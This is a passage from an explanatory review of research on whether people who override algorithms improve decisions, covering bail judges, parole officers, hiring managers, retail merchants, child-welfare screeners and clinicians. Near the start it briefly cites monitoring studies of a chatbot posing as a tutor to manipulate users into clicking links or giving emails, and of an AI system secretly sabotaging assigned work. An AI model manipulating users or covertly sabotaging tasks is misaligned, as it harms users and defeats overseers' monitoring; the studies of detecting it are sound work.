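Green and Chen's participants had no way to check the algorithm's predictions. A careful reader may find an error in a defendant's file, but nothing in it can show whether he will miss court next month. Many decisions where institutions rely on overrides are predictions of this kind. The gains in the quiz and the debt cases therefore transfer poorly to bail or lending, except where the reviewer is checking a fact that went into the prediction.

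A reviewer also needs to make different mistakes from the algorithm. If both fail on the same cases, even choosing perfectly between their answers adds nothing. Xu and colleagues found the clearest differences between people's mistakes and the model's in conversations where a chatbot posing as a tutor might be trying to get the user to click a suspicious link or give away an email address. People spotted social manipulation that the model missed, but overlooked technical threats that it detected.

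Even when people and the model make different mistakes, their disagreement is useful only if something indicates who is right. In the debt cases, the cited passages could do that. In another set of records, some showing an AI system secretly sabotaging its assigned work, people and the model disagreed on 60% of cases. Choosing between them by confidence produced no gain, because the model's confidence was as high when it was wrong as when it was right.

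### Would real reviewers do better?

One objection is that these participants were amateurs with little at stake, who knew less about each case than a real decision-maker would. The point about expertise has some support. Vaccaro and colleagues found gains when people outperformed the algorithm, which experts are more likely to do, and Xu and colleagues accept that specialists might have changed their results. But in the pooled experiments, which included doctors as well as students and online workers, the type of participant made no significant difference, though this is a weak test because different kinds of people did different tasks.

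In the quiz, skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using the AI, and some of the strongest teams rejected too much good advice. When a team and one AI gave the same wrong answer and the other AI was correct, the team failed to switch to the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

The stakes in these experiments were low. Green and Chen paid a bonus of at most $2, and the law students received gift cards and dinner. But high stakes do not guarantee careful review. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 real requests for default judgment and found six with defects serious enough that the court should have refused them, but it had refused none. The unaided students, who had nothing at stake in the result, rejected 73% of the cases with such defects. They had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys have about four minutes. The numbers are small, but the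 comparison suggests that time and a clear procedure can matter more than the stakes.

These experiments measure what people add when they know little more about a case than the algorithm does. Green and Chen's participants saw the same facts about borrowers as the model did. For defendants, they also saw race and gender, which the model did not use. The law students and their assistant read the same files. Because of selective labels, the pretrial experiment left out every defendant whom a judge had kept in jail, and some of them may have been jailed because of something the judge learned that was not in the data. A judge who hears from an officer about a threat to a witness has information the algorithm lacks, and her override could be better than those of the participants.

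## Do judges' overrides improve decisions about bail, sentencing and parole?

Bail judges often have information about a defendant that the algorithm lacks, but most judges in a mid-Atlantic city made worse decisions than the algorithm would have made alone. Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided there between October 2016 and March 2020. On average, 15.9% of released defendants missed court or were arrested again, and the researchers estimate that the judges' discretion added 2.4 percentage points to that rate.

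By contrast, the randomised trial in Dane County favoured the judge. The two studies count errors differently, which explains much of the disagreement.

### Estimating what the algorithm would have achieved

To compare a judge who releases 80% of defendants with the algorithm at the same release rate, Angelova and colleagues need to know how many people would have misbehaved if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The court's records don't show this directly because they record misconduct only for defendants who were actually released, a problem known as selective labels.

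The researchers get around this problem by using the court's rota. The court sits day and night, and judges cover it in shifts. Among defendants arrested at the same time and place, the assignment of judges is close to random, and the researchers checked that different judges received defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The estimate then takes three steps.

1. Pick a cut-off on the risk score and look only at defendants at or below it. If one judge had released all of the defendants she saw in this group, their misconduct rate would be a fair estimate for the whole group, because chance gave her a representative sample. Few judges are that lenient, so the researchers plot every judge's misconduct rate against the share of the group that she released, fit a straight line, and read off the value at 100%.
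2. Repeat this for other cut-offs. The results trace the algorithm's misconduct rate at release rates from just under 70% up to 100%, and each judge can be set against the point that matches her own release rate.
3. Count the judges who did better and worse than the algorithm, correcting for luck, since a judge with few cases can easily land on the wrong side by chance.

The line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, a little over 80% of the total, and 14.7% for all defendants. A court that chose whom to release by lottery could also expect 14.7%, whatever share it released, because a random selection has the same average risk as the whole group. So a judge who released just over 80% of defendants, 16% of whom misbehaved, did worse than both the algorithm and a lottery.

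This method produced the findings that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 69% did worse than a lottery. The 69% and the 2.4 points come from the 2023 working paper. The abstract of the 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* repeats the 90%, and Angelova and colleagues there describe most judges' overrides as "no better than random".

The comparison with a lottery is the less certain of the two. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share of judges who did worse than a lottery could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The algorithm beats a lottery by only about one point at this release rate, so a judge who does slightly worse than the algorithm can also do worse than a lottery. Risk tools for bail are only moderately good at ranking people. Dyevre cites a review of six such tools that found scores between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard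 measure of ranking, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The comparison with the algorithm does not depend heavily on extending the line to 100%. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any outcome among the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without the random assignment, the same records would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse.

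### Releasing the wrong people

The paper's averages imply that about 71% of the defendants whom judges released against a recommendation to detain neither missed court nor were arrested again. If a needless detention is as bad as a wrongful release, these overrides, judged individually, helped more often than they did harm.

But the judges also detained people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. In 1,000 cases, they overruled it to release roughly 86 defendants and to detain roughly 100. In effect, they made a bad trade, because about 29% of the people they released misbehaved, while the average defendant recommended for release had about a 14% chance of doing so. The trade could have been justified if the judges had detained only the riskiest of the people recommended for release, but the estimates suggest that they did not identify them.

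Angelova and colleagues calculate that automating the decisions while keeping the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences or missed court dates a year. They also point out that if the court released everybody, about 1,950 more people a year, it could expect a lower misconduct rate among released defendants than it had (14.7% against 15.9%), though that gap is within the margin of error. Releasing everybody would also mean more misconduct in total, because more people would be free to commit it.

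### What the better judges did differently

About one judge in ten did better than the algorithm. This was probably not luck, because judges who did well in the earlier half of their cases tended to do well in the later half too. A judge predicted from the earlier half to be one percentage point worse than the algorithm was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the later half.

Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm from the rest. Both groups overrode it about equally often and released similar shares of defendants at every risk score. They also treated the facts that the algorithm uses in similar ways. For instance, both were 13 to 15 points less likely to release somebody on probation or parole than other defendants with the same score. A judge's experience, gender, race and politics did not predict which group she was in, but former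 police officers were about 25 points less likely to be among the better judges.

The remaining explanation is private information, meaning facts about defendants that the judges had and the algorithm did not. The researchers trained one model to imitate the better judges' release decisions and another to imitate the weaker judges', using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models, which behave like judges with no private information, performed almost identically. The better judges had lower defendant misconduct rates than their model, and the weaker judges had higher rates than theirs. Private information therefore seems to have helped the better judges and hurt the weaker ones.

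The weaker judges were especially reluctant to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact helped much in predicting misconduct. They were more willing than the better judges to release people with an aggravating factor on their report or a charge of violence against an adult, even though both facts predicted misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's ability to pay.

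Weaker judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the drop reaching about 12 points in the second shift. The better judges' release rates did not measurably change.

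Some of the better judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to require pretrial supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs or alcohol, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, defendants released by judges who order them will have a lower misconduct rate, even if those judges are no better at telling who is dangerous.

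A court could not easily use these results to decide which judges to let override the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. Some judges in the better group may well be worse than the algorithm.

### The trial in Dane County

The Dane County trial tested a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment. It uses a defendant's age and nine facts about criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release on a signature. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier analysis of the trial. The later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues covers 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled, and they present it as an illustration of their method rather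 than the trial's final result.

Seeing the algorithm's recommendation did not much change the judge's error rate or make the judge noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject. The judge did better than the recommendations alone, mainly because following them would have meant requiring cash bail from more people who would have behaved without it.

| | Mid-Atlantic city (Angelova and colleagues) | Dane County (Ben-Michael and colleagues) |
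|---|---|---|
| Judges | 62 | 1 |
| Cases | 37,855 | 1,891 |
| Decision | Release or detention | Signature or cash bail |
| Misconduct | Missed court or any new arrest | Missed court, new crime and new violent crime, each on its own |
| Share for whom the algorithm recommended the harsher option | 16% | 36% |
| Share for whom judges chose the harsher option | 17% | 25% |
| Terms of the comparison | Algorithm adjusted to each judge's release rate | Algorithm's recommendations as they stood |
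| Did any judge decide without advice? | No | Yes, in about half of cases |

In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges and the algorithm were about equally harsh on average, and the researchers adjusted for any remaining difference for each judge. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail far more often than the judge imposed it, and the comparison does not adjust for this. About 5% of the arrestees in the sample were arrested for a new violent crime. If that figure would have been similar without any cash bail, the algorithm, which recommended cash bail for 36% of arrestees, was wrong about at least 31% of all arrestees. The judge, who imposed it on 25%, was wrong about at least 20%, and never imposing it would have been wrong about only 5%. The judge's error rate on violent crime could therefore be 11 points lower than the algorithm's even if the judge was no better at identifying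 who would be arrested for one.

The trial is good evidence that the judge's overrides improved on these particular recommendations, but weaker evidence that the judge predicted better than the formula. The county might have gained some of the same benefit by raising the score at which the formula recommends cash bail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues allow for disagreement about harshness by varying how bad one error is relative to the other. For violent crime, the evidence favours the judge if demanding cash unnecessarily is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone on a signature who then commits a violent crime. Many people would set the ratio much lower, and at those values the evidence favours neither the judge nor the algorithm. For missed court dates the threshold is 1.63, which makes the judge's advantage on that outcome less secure than the paper's introduction implies. The evidence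 did not favour the algorithm at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

The researchers also gave Llama 3, a language model, the same facts about each defendant. Its recommendations, too, would have required cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did. They instructed the model to recommend cash bail if the risks were "too high" without defining a threshold, so this test has the same problem as the comparison with the Public Safety Assessment.

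A single judge held all the hearings analyzed in the Dane County trial, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). If one judge in ten in the mid-Atlantic city could beat an algorithm, the Dane County judge may be another who can. But only the trial can show whether advice helps a judge, because every judge in the mid-Atlantic study had the algorithm's report.

### When a recommendation works as cover

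In *Human decisions and machine predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) simulated a bail court that followed an algorithm and found that it could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or jail 42% fewer people without more crime. Dyevre finds that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions in real courts, where judges keep the final say. He notes that judges often override the tools and that there is little evidence on when this helps.

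Kentucky's experience suggests that something other than better evidence about risk changes judges' minds, so disagreement about risk may not be their only reason for overriding. *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023) explains that judges there began receiving recommendations in June 2011, but only for defendants below a certain risk score. Defendants just above the cut-off can therefore be compared with those just below it.

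The recommendation contained no new prediction, yet judges became more lenient near the cut-off. If Albright is right that the recommendation worked by shifting blame away from judges, some who had required money bail from these defendants may already have agreed with the algorithm that the defendants were fairly safe. An override rate would count such decisions as disagreement with the algorithm, even though the judges were protecting themselves from blame.

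The cover that an algorithm's recommendation gives judges does not by itself make their decisions more accurate. Angelova and colleagues found little change in misconduct rates when judges followed more recommendations to detain just before an election. Albright's result shows how judges decided, but not whether their additional lenient decisions were right.

### Parole officers in Georgia

Parole officers in Georgia decide how closely to supervise people after prison. An algorithm scores each person from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8 and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, used the random assignment of officers to compare similar people among 8,352 with scores near a threshold between these levels. Officers assigned 15% of the 8,352 to closer supervision than the algorithm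 recommended and 11% to lighter supervision.

Assamidanov and Powell report that assigning people to closer supervision than recommended reduced reoffending, while assigning them to lighter supervision had no significant effect. Before adjustment, 55% of the people given closer supervision were rearrested within three years, compared with 63% of those given lighter supervision and 62% of those whose officers followed the recommendation. The researchers consider both kinds of override useful because closer supervision prevented crime and lighter supervision saved money with no apparent increase in reoffending. Powell works for the state department whose officers made these decisions.

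Unlike a bail override, a parole override changes how a person is treated while free. If closer supervision prevents crime for nearly everyone, an officer could get the same result by choosing people for it at random. To show that officers chose well, researchers would have to compare the people officers moved to closer supervision with an equal number of similar people moved by lottery. Researchers detected no increase in crime among people moved to lighter supervision, but there may still have been one.

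The records suggest that the officers were more concerned about violence than drugs. People they moved up had more past arrests for violence than those whose officers followed the algorithm (1.32 on average against 0.92), fewer for drugs (1.26 against 1.89), and had served longer prison terms. The study counts any new arrest for a felony or misdemeanour as reoffending, but an officer who worries more about an assault than about a drug arrest may reasonably supervise a person with a violent record more closely, even if that person is no more likely than others to be arrested again.

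### Were the judges pursuing other aims?

Judges may have similar reasons for departing from an algorithm. In Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil argues that algorithms address simple questions and often leave out more important ones. She considers whom to jail before trial a philosophical and political question. If she is right, judges can look inaccurate simply because researchers scored them on an aim they were not pursuing.

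By law, judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only the risk of misconduct, and the court tells them so explicitly. A judge who kept somebody in jail for refusing to admit guilt would be breaking the rules. The judges might have had other aims anyway, so Angelova and colleagues tested several.

Most of the judges also did worse than the algorithm when the researchers counted only new arrests, or only arrests for violence. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse, almost the same share as before. This is evidence against the possibility that the judges seemed to do worse only because they tolerated missed court dates and concentrated on preventing serious crime.

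A willingness to give up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally does not explain why the less accurate judges did badly. About a third of the judges produced smaller gaps than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave, but these tended to be the more accurate judges.

The researchers also repeated the comparison separately by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. A judge who releases young defendants more readily because she thinks jail is especially bad for them might look like a poor predictor overall, since she releases some risky young people in place of safer older ones. When only young defendants are compared, her general leniency towards them no longer counts against her, because the algorithm has to release the same share of them. In every group, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

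These tests can't detect a judge's aim if it is unrelated to the recorded groups. For example, a judge might release a riskier defendant because he is the only person looking after a small child. Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate also treats every detention as equally harmful, which few people would accept if one defendant would lose a job and home and another would not. The law in this city forbids judges to consider such things, so the result is a sound measure of how well they do the job the law gives them. Someone who thinks the law is too narrow could still defend some of the overrides.

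The objection is much stronger in sentencing. Judges may consult a risk score when sentencing, as Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted in *State v. Loomis*, but they may also consider how much punishment an offender deserves and whether a sentence will deter others. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2022) studied Virginia after it began giving judges risk scores in felony cases. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

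Part of the reason was that judges often gave young offenders lenient sentences despite their high risk scores. The scores were high because youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. Courts have long been more lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame for what they do. A judge who departs from a high score for this reason may fully accept the algorithm's estimate of the risk, but an evaluation based on later arrests would still count her decision as a mistake.

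## What happens when managers and caseworkers override?

Businesses usually have narrower aims than criminal courts, such as keeping call-centre staff or selling a shop's stock, so it is easier to tell whether their managers' overrides work. By these standards, managers who overrode an algorithm did worse on average in two large studies. The best evidence for overriding comes from a child-abuse hotline, where screeners often made up for wrong risk scores without knowing the scores were wrong.

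### Hiring against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studies 15 firms that hired for the same low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The data cover 265,648 hires, 91,319 of them made after the firms introduced an online test of applicants' skills, personality and reactions to situations at work. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on how earlier applicants' answers related to their later performance. Managers saw the colour but not the applicant's answers about personality or cognitive skills. The firms encouraged managers to consider the colour but let them hire whoever they preferred.

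The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and they spent the first weeks of that time in paid training. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could estimate its effect. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues measured overriding by counting an exception each time a manager passed over an applicant for someone with a worse colour. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose she has to hire two people from three greens and two yellows. If she hires one green and one yellow, she makes two exceptions, because she passed over two greens for the yellow. The most she could have made is six, by hiring both yellows, so her exception rate is one third. Unlike an override rate, this measure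 accounts for the applicants she had to choose from. The average exception rate was 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations ended up with staff who left sooner. If they had gone against the test only when they knew something useful about an applicant, their staff should have been better. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6% shorter stays. The researchers estimate that a firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose managers made many (the 90th). Locations with more exceptions also gained less from introducing the test.

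Managers were not randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions, so the researchers had to consider other explanations. The firms' data show hires but not offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant declined would wrongly appear to have overridden the test. But the result also held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely to have happened.

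The greens in a given pool might also have been weak in ways that the test missed. Because of selective labels, nobody can know how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, but the same firm hired some passed-over applicants in a later month. Among these, greens stayed roughly 14% longer and yellows roughly 12% longer than the reds whom managers had hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that difference could be due to chance.

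Managers might have cared more about speed than about how long people stayed. The researchers had data on hourly output for about a quarter of the hires, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired faster workers.

These results do not show that every exception was a mistake. A manager who makes few may choose them well, and a ban would prevent those too. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could restrict the managers who make the most exceptions, or tell managers more about how their hires turned out. They also warn that limits on discretion could demoralise managers, and that a manager's judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs. The managers in this study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

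### Deciding which car parts to stock

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha report a randomised experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer used software to pick out products that particular stores should stop selling. Its merchants, the employees who manage the product range, could overrule the software and keep a product on the shelves. For each product, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and the merchant in the rest.

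The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They increased profits on products in the growth stage, when sales are still rising, but reduced profits on mature and declining products. A plausible explanation is that software has little sales history to learn from when a part is new, while a merchant may know that a popular car is getting old enough to need it. For a part that has sold steadily for years, the sales record already contains most of what the merchant knows.

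*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, in which merchants could change the sales forecast that a stocking algorithm used to work out what each store should carry. This is not an override in the strict sense, because the merchants changed the algorithm's input rather than its recommendation. Profitability was 4.92% higher than with full automation.

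When Kesavan and colleagues ranked 17,476 products by the previous year's earnings, the top tenth accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain. The merchants' changes reduced profits for some low-earning products. As in the earlier experiment, newer products benefited. The merchants made forecasts much more accurate for growth products but barely changed their accuracy for established ones.

Having people correct an algorithm's inputs and leave its outputs alone makes sense, since the merchant contributes what she knows about demand and the software does the arithmetic. But the two experiments don't establish that this works better, because they also differed in the products and decisions they covered, and neither directly compared the two kinds of correction.

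People do not reliably improve forecasts either. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in *Forecast value added in demand planning*. In these studies, people had adjusted software's predictions of sales. The adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it less accurate, while lowering one usually helped, especially if the change was large.

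### A hotline with wrong risk scores

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County used a tool that advised them on which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused it to produce wrong scores, which created an unusual test of whether people can overrule an algorithm they do not understand. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how the screeners responded to those scores.

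The county had launched the tool in August 2016. At that time, it scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of removal from home and on the risk of another report to the hotline. The screener saw the highest of these scores for any child in the case. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory screen-in". The screener could still decide against an investigation with a supervisor's approval.

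The fault occurred because some of the database queries that supplied the tool with information wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history in the child-welfare system could appear to have none. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared both sets with the screeners' decisions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. They excluded reports that the law requires the county to investigate.

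When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, screeners sent almost 60% of families for investigation, compared with about 30% of other families in that range. If screeners had simply followed the tool, families with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not the score was right.

The screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. In most ranges they treated these families much like families with correct scores. They did somewhat better at the top of the scale, where they overrode 34% of all mandatory flags and 43% of the mistaken ones. But at those rates, mistaken flags would make up most of the overrides only if about 40% or more of all flags were mistaken, which seems unlikely when most scores were right or close. Overriding a correct flag isn't necessarily an error, though, because a screener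 may have a good reason not to investigate a family correctly scored as high-risk, such as a very recent investigation by the county.

The tool did not explain its scores or show the information behind them. But the screeners had taken the call themselves, and they could look up the family in the county's records, which still held the history that the fault had left out of the tool's calculation. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without a score.

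De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation of the score could have helped or hurt. If screeners had seen the inputs, they might have noticed the zeros and discovered the fault, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped checking the records. The researchers also question whether screeners who have never worked without the tool would do as well.

The screeners may not have detected any errors. A screener who reads the records and gives the score little weight will tend to agree with the correct score, because it comes from the same records. They did give the tool some weight. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the families whose correct score put them in the mandatory group, up from 58% before, while the overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%. But the displayed score seems to have made little difference within this group, since screeners were as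 likely to investigate when the removal score was more than 12 points too low as when the tool had flagged the case. It is unclear why the tool's arrival changed decisions about these families if the displayed score did not. Errors that large were probably rare, so the estimate for them may be imprecise.

The study mainly tests whether screeners agreed with the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction. Some evidence suggests that they chose well. In the same 11 to 15 range, social workers who visited the families offered services to more than half of those with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others. But an offer of services is another official's decision rather than a measure of harm to a child, and this evidence exists only for families that the county investigated. The study therefore cannot show whether a screener wrongly dismissed a report, or how many children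 in danger the screeners found or missed.

People may also correct errors in one direction more than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on judges in Maryland who received wrong sentencing recommendations because of clerical mistakes. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. The Allegheny screeners showed the opposite tendency and were better at finding risk that the tool had missed. Both patterns could reflect reviewers' inclinations as well as their ability to spot mistakes.

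### Did the screeners narrow the racial gap?

Later research on the same hotline suggests that the screeners' discretion also reduced racial disparities. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, summarise the findings of Cheng and colleagues (2022). The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, but was 9% with the screeners making the decisions.

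How much credit the screeners deserve is debatable. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool and found no significant change in racial disparities, though investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. This finding and that of Cheng and colleagues can both be true because Cheng and colleagues compared the screeners with what the tool would have done alone, while De-Arteaga and colleagues compared them with screeners who had no tool. Together, the results suggest that the screeners mostly stopped the tool from widening the racial gap and did little to narrow the existing one.

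The 20% figure is also hypothetical, because the county never let the algorithm decide alone. Estimating what it would have done requires choosing the score that would trigger an investigation, and a different cut-off could produce a different gap.

A smaller racial gap does not prove that decisions improved, because screeners could narrow it by investigating more white families needlessly or by missing Black children who were in danger. Discretion can also widen disparities. Lee and colleagues point to Albright's research in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

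### Two scores for the same applicant

The Allegheny fault was an accident, and researchers could not ethically recreate it by giving officials scores they knew were wrong. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem at a highly selective American university during its 2022 admissions cycle by building two models that were about equally accurate at predicting whether the university would admit an applicant. The models used the same kinds of information and differed only in that one was trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two.

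The models gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one randomly chosen model and did not know which model it was.

Among the 14,305 applicants whom the models scored differently, showing officers the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The effect did not grow consistently as the two scores moved further apart. Lee and colleagues conclude that officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw, and that the data rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an increase of one point would still improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

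Strictly, the officers had nothing to override, because the score came without a recommendation. The university offered it as a rough guide to which applications to read first or more closely. The officers may have given it little weight, or they may have relied on it but treated a difference of a point or two as unimportant. Lee and colleagues cannot tell which, and the distinction matters for any institution that gives the score more weight.

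They explicitly warn against reading the result as an endorsement of human review. The result does not show that the officers did the checking that oversight policies assume, or that either model was fit for its purpose. Both models learned from the university's past decisions and may have reproduced any unfairness in them. An officer who ignored every score, good or bad, would have produced the same result. In admissions there was no correct answer to compare decisions with, whereas the researchers in Allegheny County could at least compare them with a corrected score.

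### When private information is worth using

In these studies, overrides helped when the reviewer had relevant information that the tool lacked. The hotline screeners had the missing family histories, and the merchants probably knew more than the software about new products. The bail judges who beat the algorithm also seem to have used private information well. This pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from comparing very different workplaces and none of the studies varied how much the reviewers knew.

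Having private information was not enough for the hiring managers. They had interviews and résumés to go on, and still hired worse when they went against the test more often. For numerical forecasts, Kesavan and colleagues give an exact condition for when a reviewer's information outweighs the errors she adds. Let *ε* be the software's error, meaning its forecast minus actual sales, and let *η* be the merchant's change to the forecast. The error after her change is *ε* + *η*, and its variance is

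var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*)

The second term is the noise that the merchant adds by changing forecasts at all. The third is negative if she tends to raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high. Leaving aside any consistent bias, her changes make the forecasts more accurate only if

cov(*ε*, *η*) < −½ var(*η*)

When a manager adds ten units to a forecast, the change improves accuracy only if the forecast was more than five units too low on average. If it was exactly five too low, it is now five too high and no more accurate. The merchants at the spare-parts chain easily met the condition for improvement. The variance of their changes was about 2,361 and the covariance between their changes and the software's errors was about −2,065, so for every ten units they changed, the software had on average been wrong by nearly nine in the opposite direction.

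A merchant who has correct information can still fail the test by making too large a change in response to it. Hiring managers may have made a similar mistake. An interview can reveal something true about an applicant, but Hoffman and colleagues cite psychological research showing that interviewers are often overconfident about how well they read people.

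## Do clinicians catch a diagnostic system's mistakes?

Clinicians in experiments miss many of a diagnostic system's errors, even though they can often examine the same evidence as the algorithm, such as a recording of a heart murmur or a scan that may show a tumour. This access ought to make medicine better suited to human review than bail or hiring. With drug-safety warnings, clinicians tend to make the opposite mistake and dismiss most of them, including some that matter.

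### Heart sounds and a failing system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people with medical training would notice a system breaking down. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 more experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each sound. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last.

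Participants' accuracy with the system fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the system alone. An accuracy of 81% means they overrode about 10% to 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught its single error. In the other three blocks they did better than the system but worse than people judging the sounds unaided, so none of the four blocks showed complementarity.

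The unaided figures come from half of the participants, who had to record their own answer before they saw the recommendation and could then change it. Their first answers were about equally accurate in every block, even the last, where the researchers had paired each recording with the visual display of a different one as a further sign of a fault. The sounds had therefore not become noticeably harder.

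Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there equals the catch rate. Participants caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Anyone who realised that the system was always wrong could have caught every error by reversing its answers.

Recording an answer before seeing the system's recommendation is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers think before they accept advice. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but in the last block the group that did this scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With only 24 people in each group, the gap could be due to chance, so the result is better evidence that the procedure failed to help than that it did harm. Anyone who disagreed with the system in that block was right, yet some participants who had recorded the right answer switched to the system's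 wrong one.

Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed the decline.

A modest decline in a system's accuracy is hard to detect from a few cases. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly by ear, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. She will disagree with a 90%-accurate system on about three sounds in ten and with a 60%-accurate one on four or five, a difference she could easily miss. But if the system were always wrong, she would disagree with it on seven or eight, so the small number of cases does not explain why so few people had noticed by the end.

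Self-doubt may be part of the explanation. Participants who answered first lost confidence in their initial answers, although those answers were no less accurate. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the system. Trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale over the whole experiment. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy made people question their own judgement when they disagreed with the system.

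The experiment covered one task, and participants had no access to the patient, the vital signs or anything else a doctor would normally consult. All participants completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results, though tiredness is less likely because unaided accuracy stayed steady. Because of the mismatch between sound and image, the last block's results cannot be attributed to the system's reliability alone. Real faults are also likely to be subtler than those of a system that is never right. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results in this sample.

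Recognising that a diagnostic system has broken down is a different task from catching one wrong diagnosis, and a hospital may be better suited to it than a doctor. The hospital can notice a sudden change in the share of patients flagged as abnormal, while each doctor sees only a few of those patients. Schlicker and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals and developers monitor systems across many patients, with doctors contributing what they observe.

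### Radiologists who gained nothing from good advice

The heart-sound participants followed too many wrong recommendations, but professional radiologists in a larger experiment gave an AI's predictions too little weight on average, and did no better with them than without. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They estimated the probability of each condition and decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up. They saw the image either alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used.

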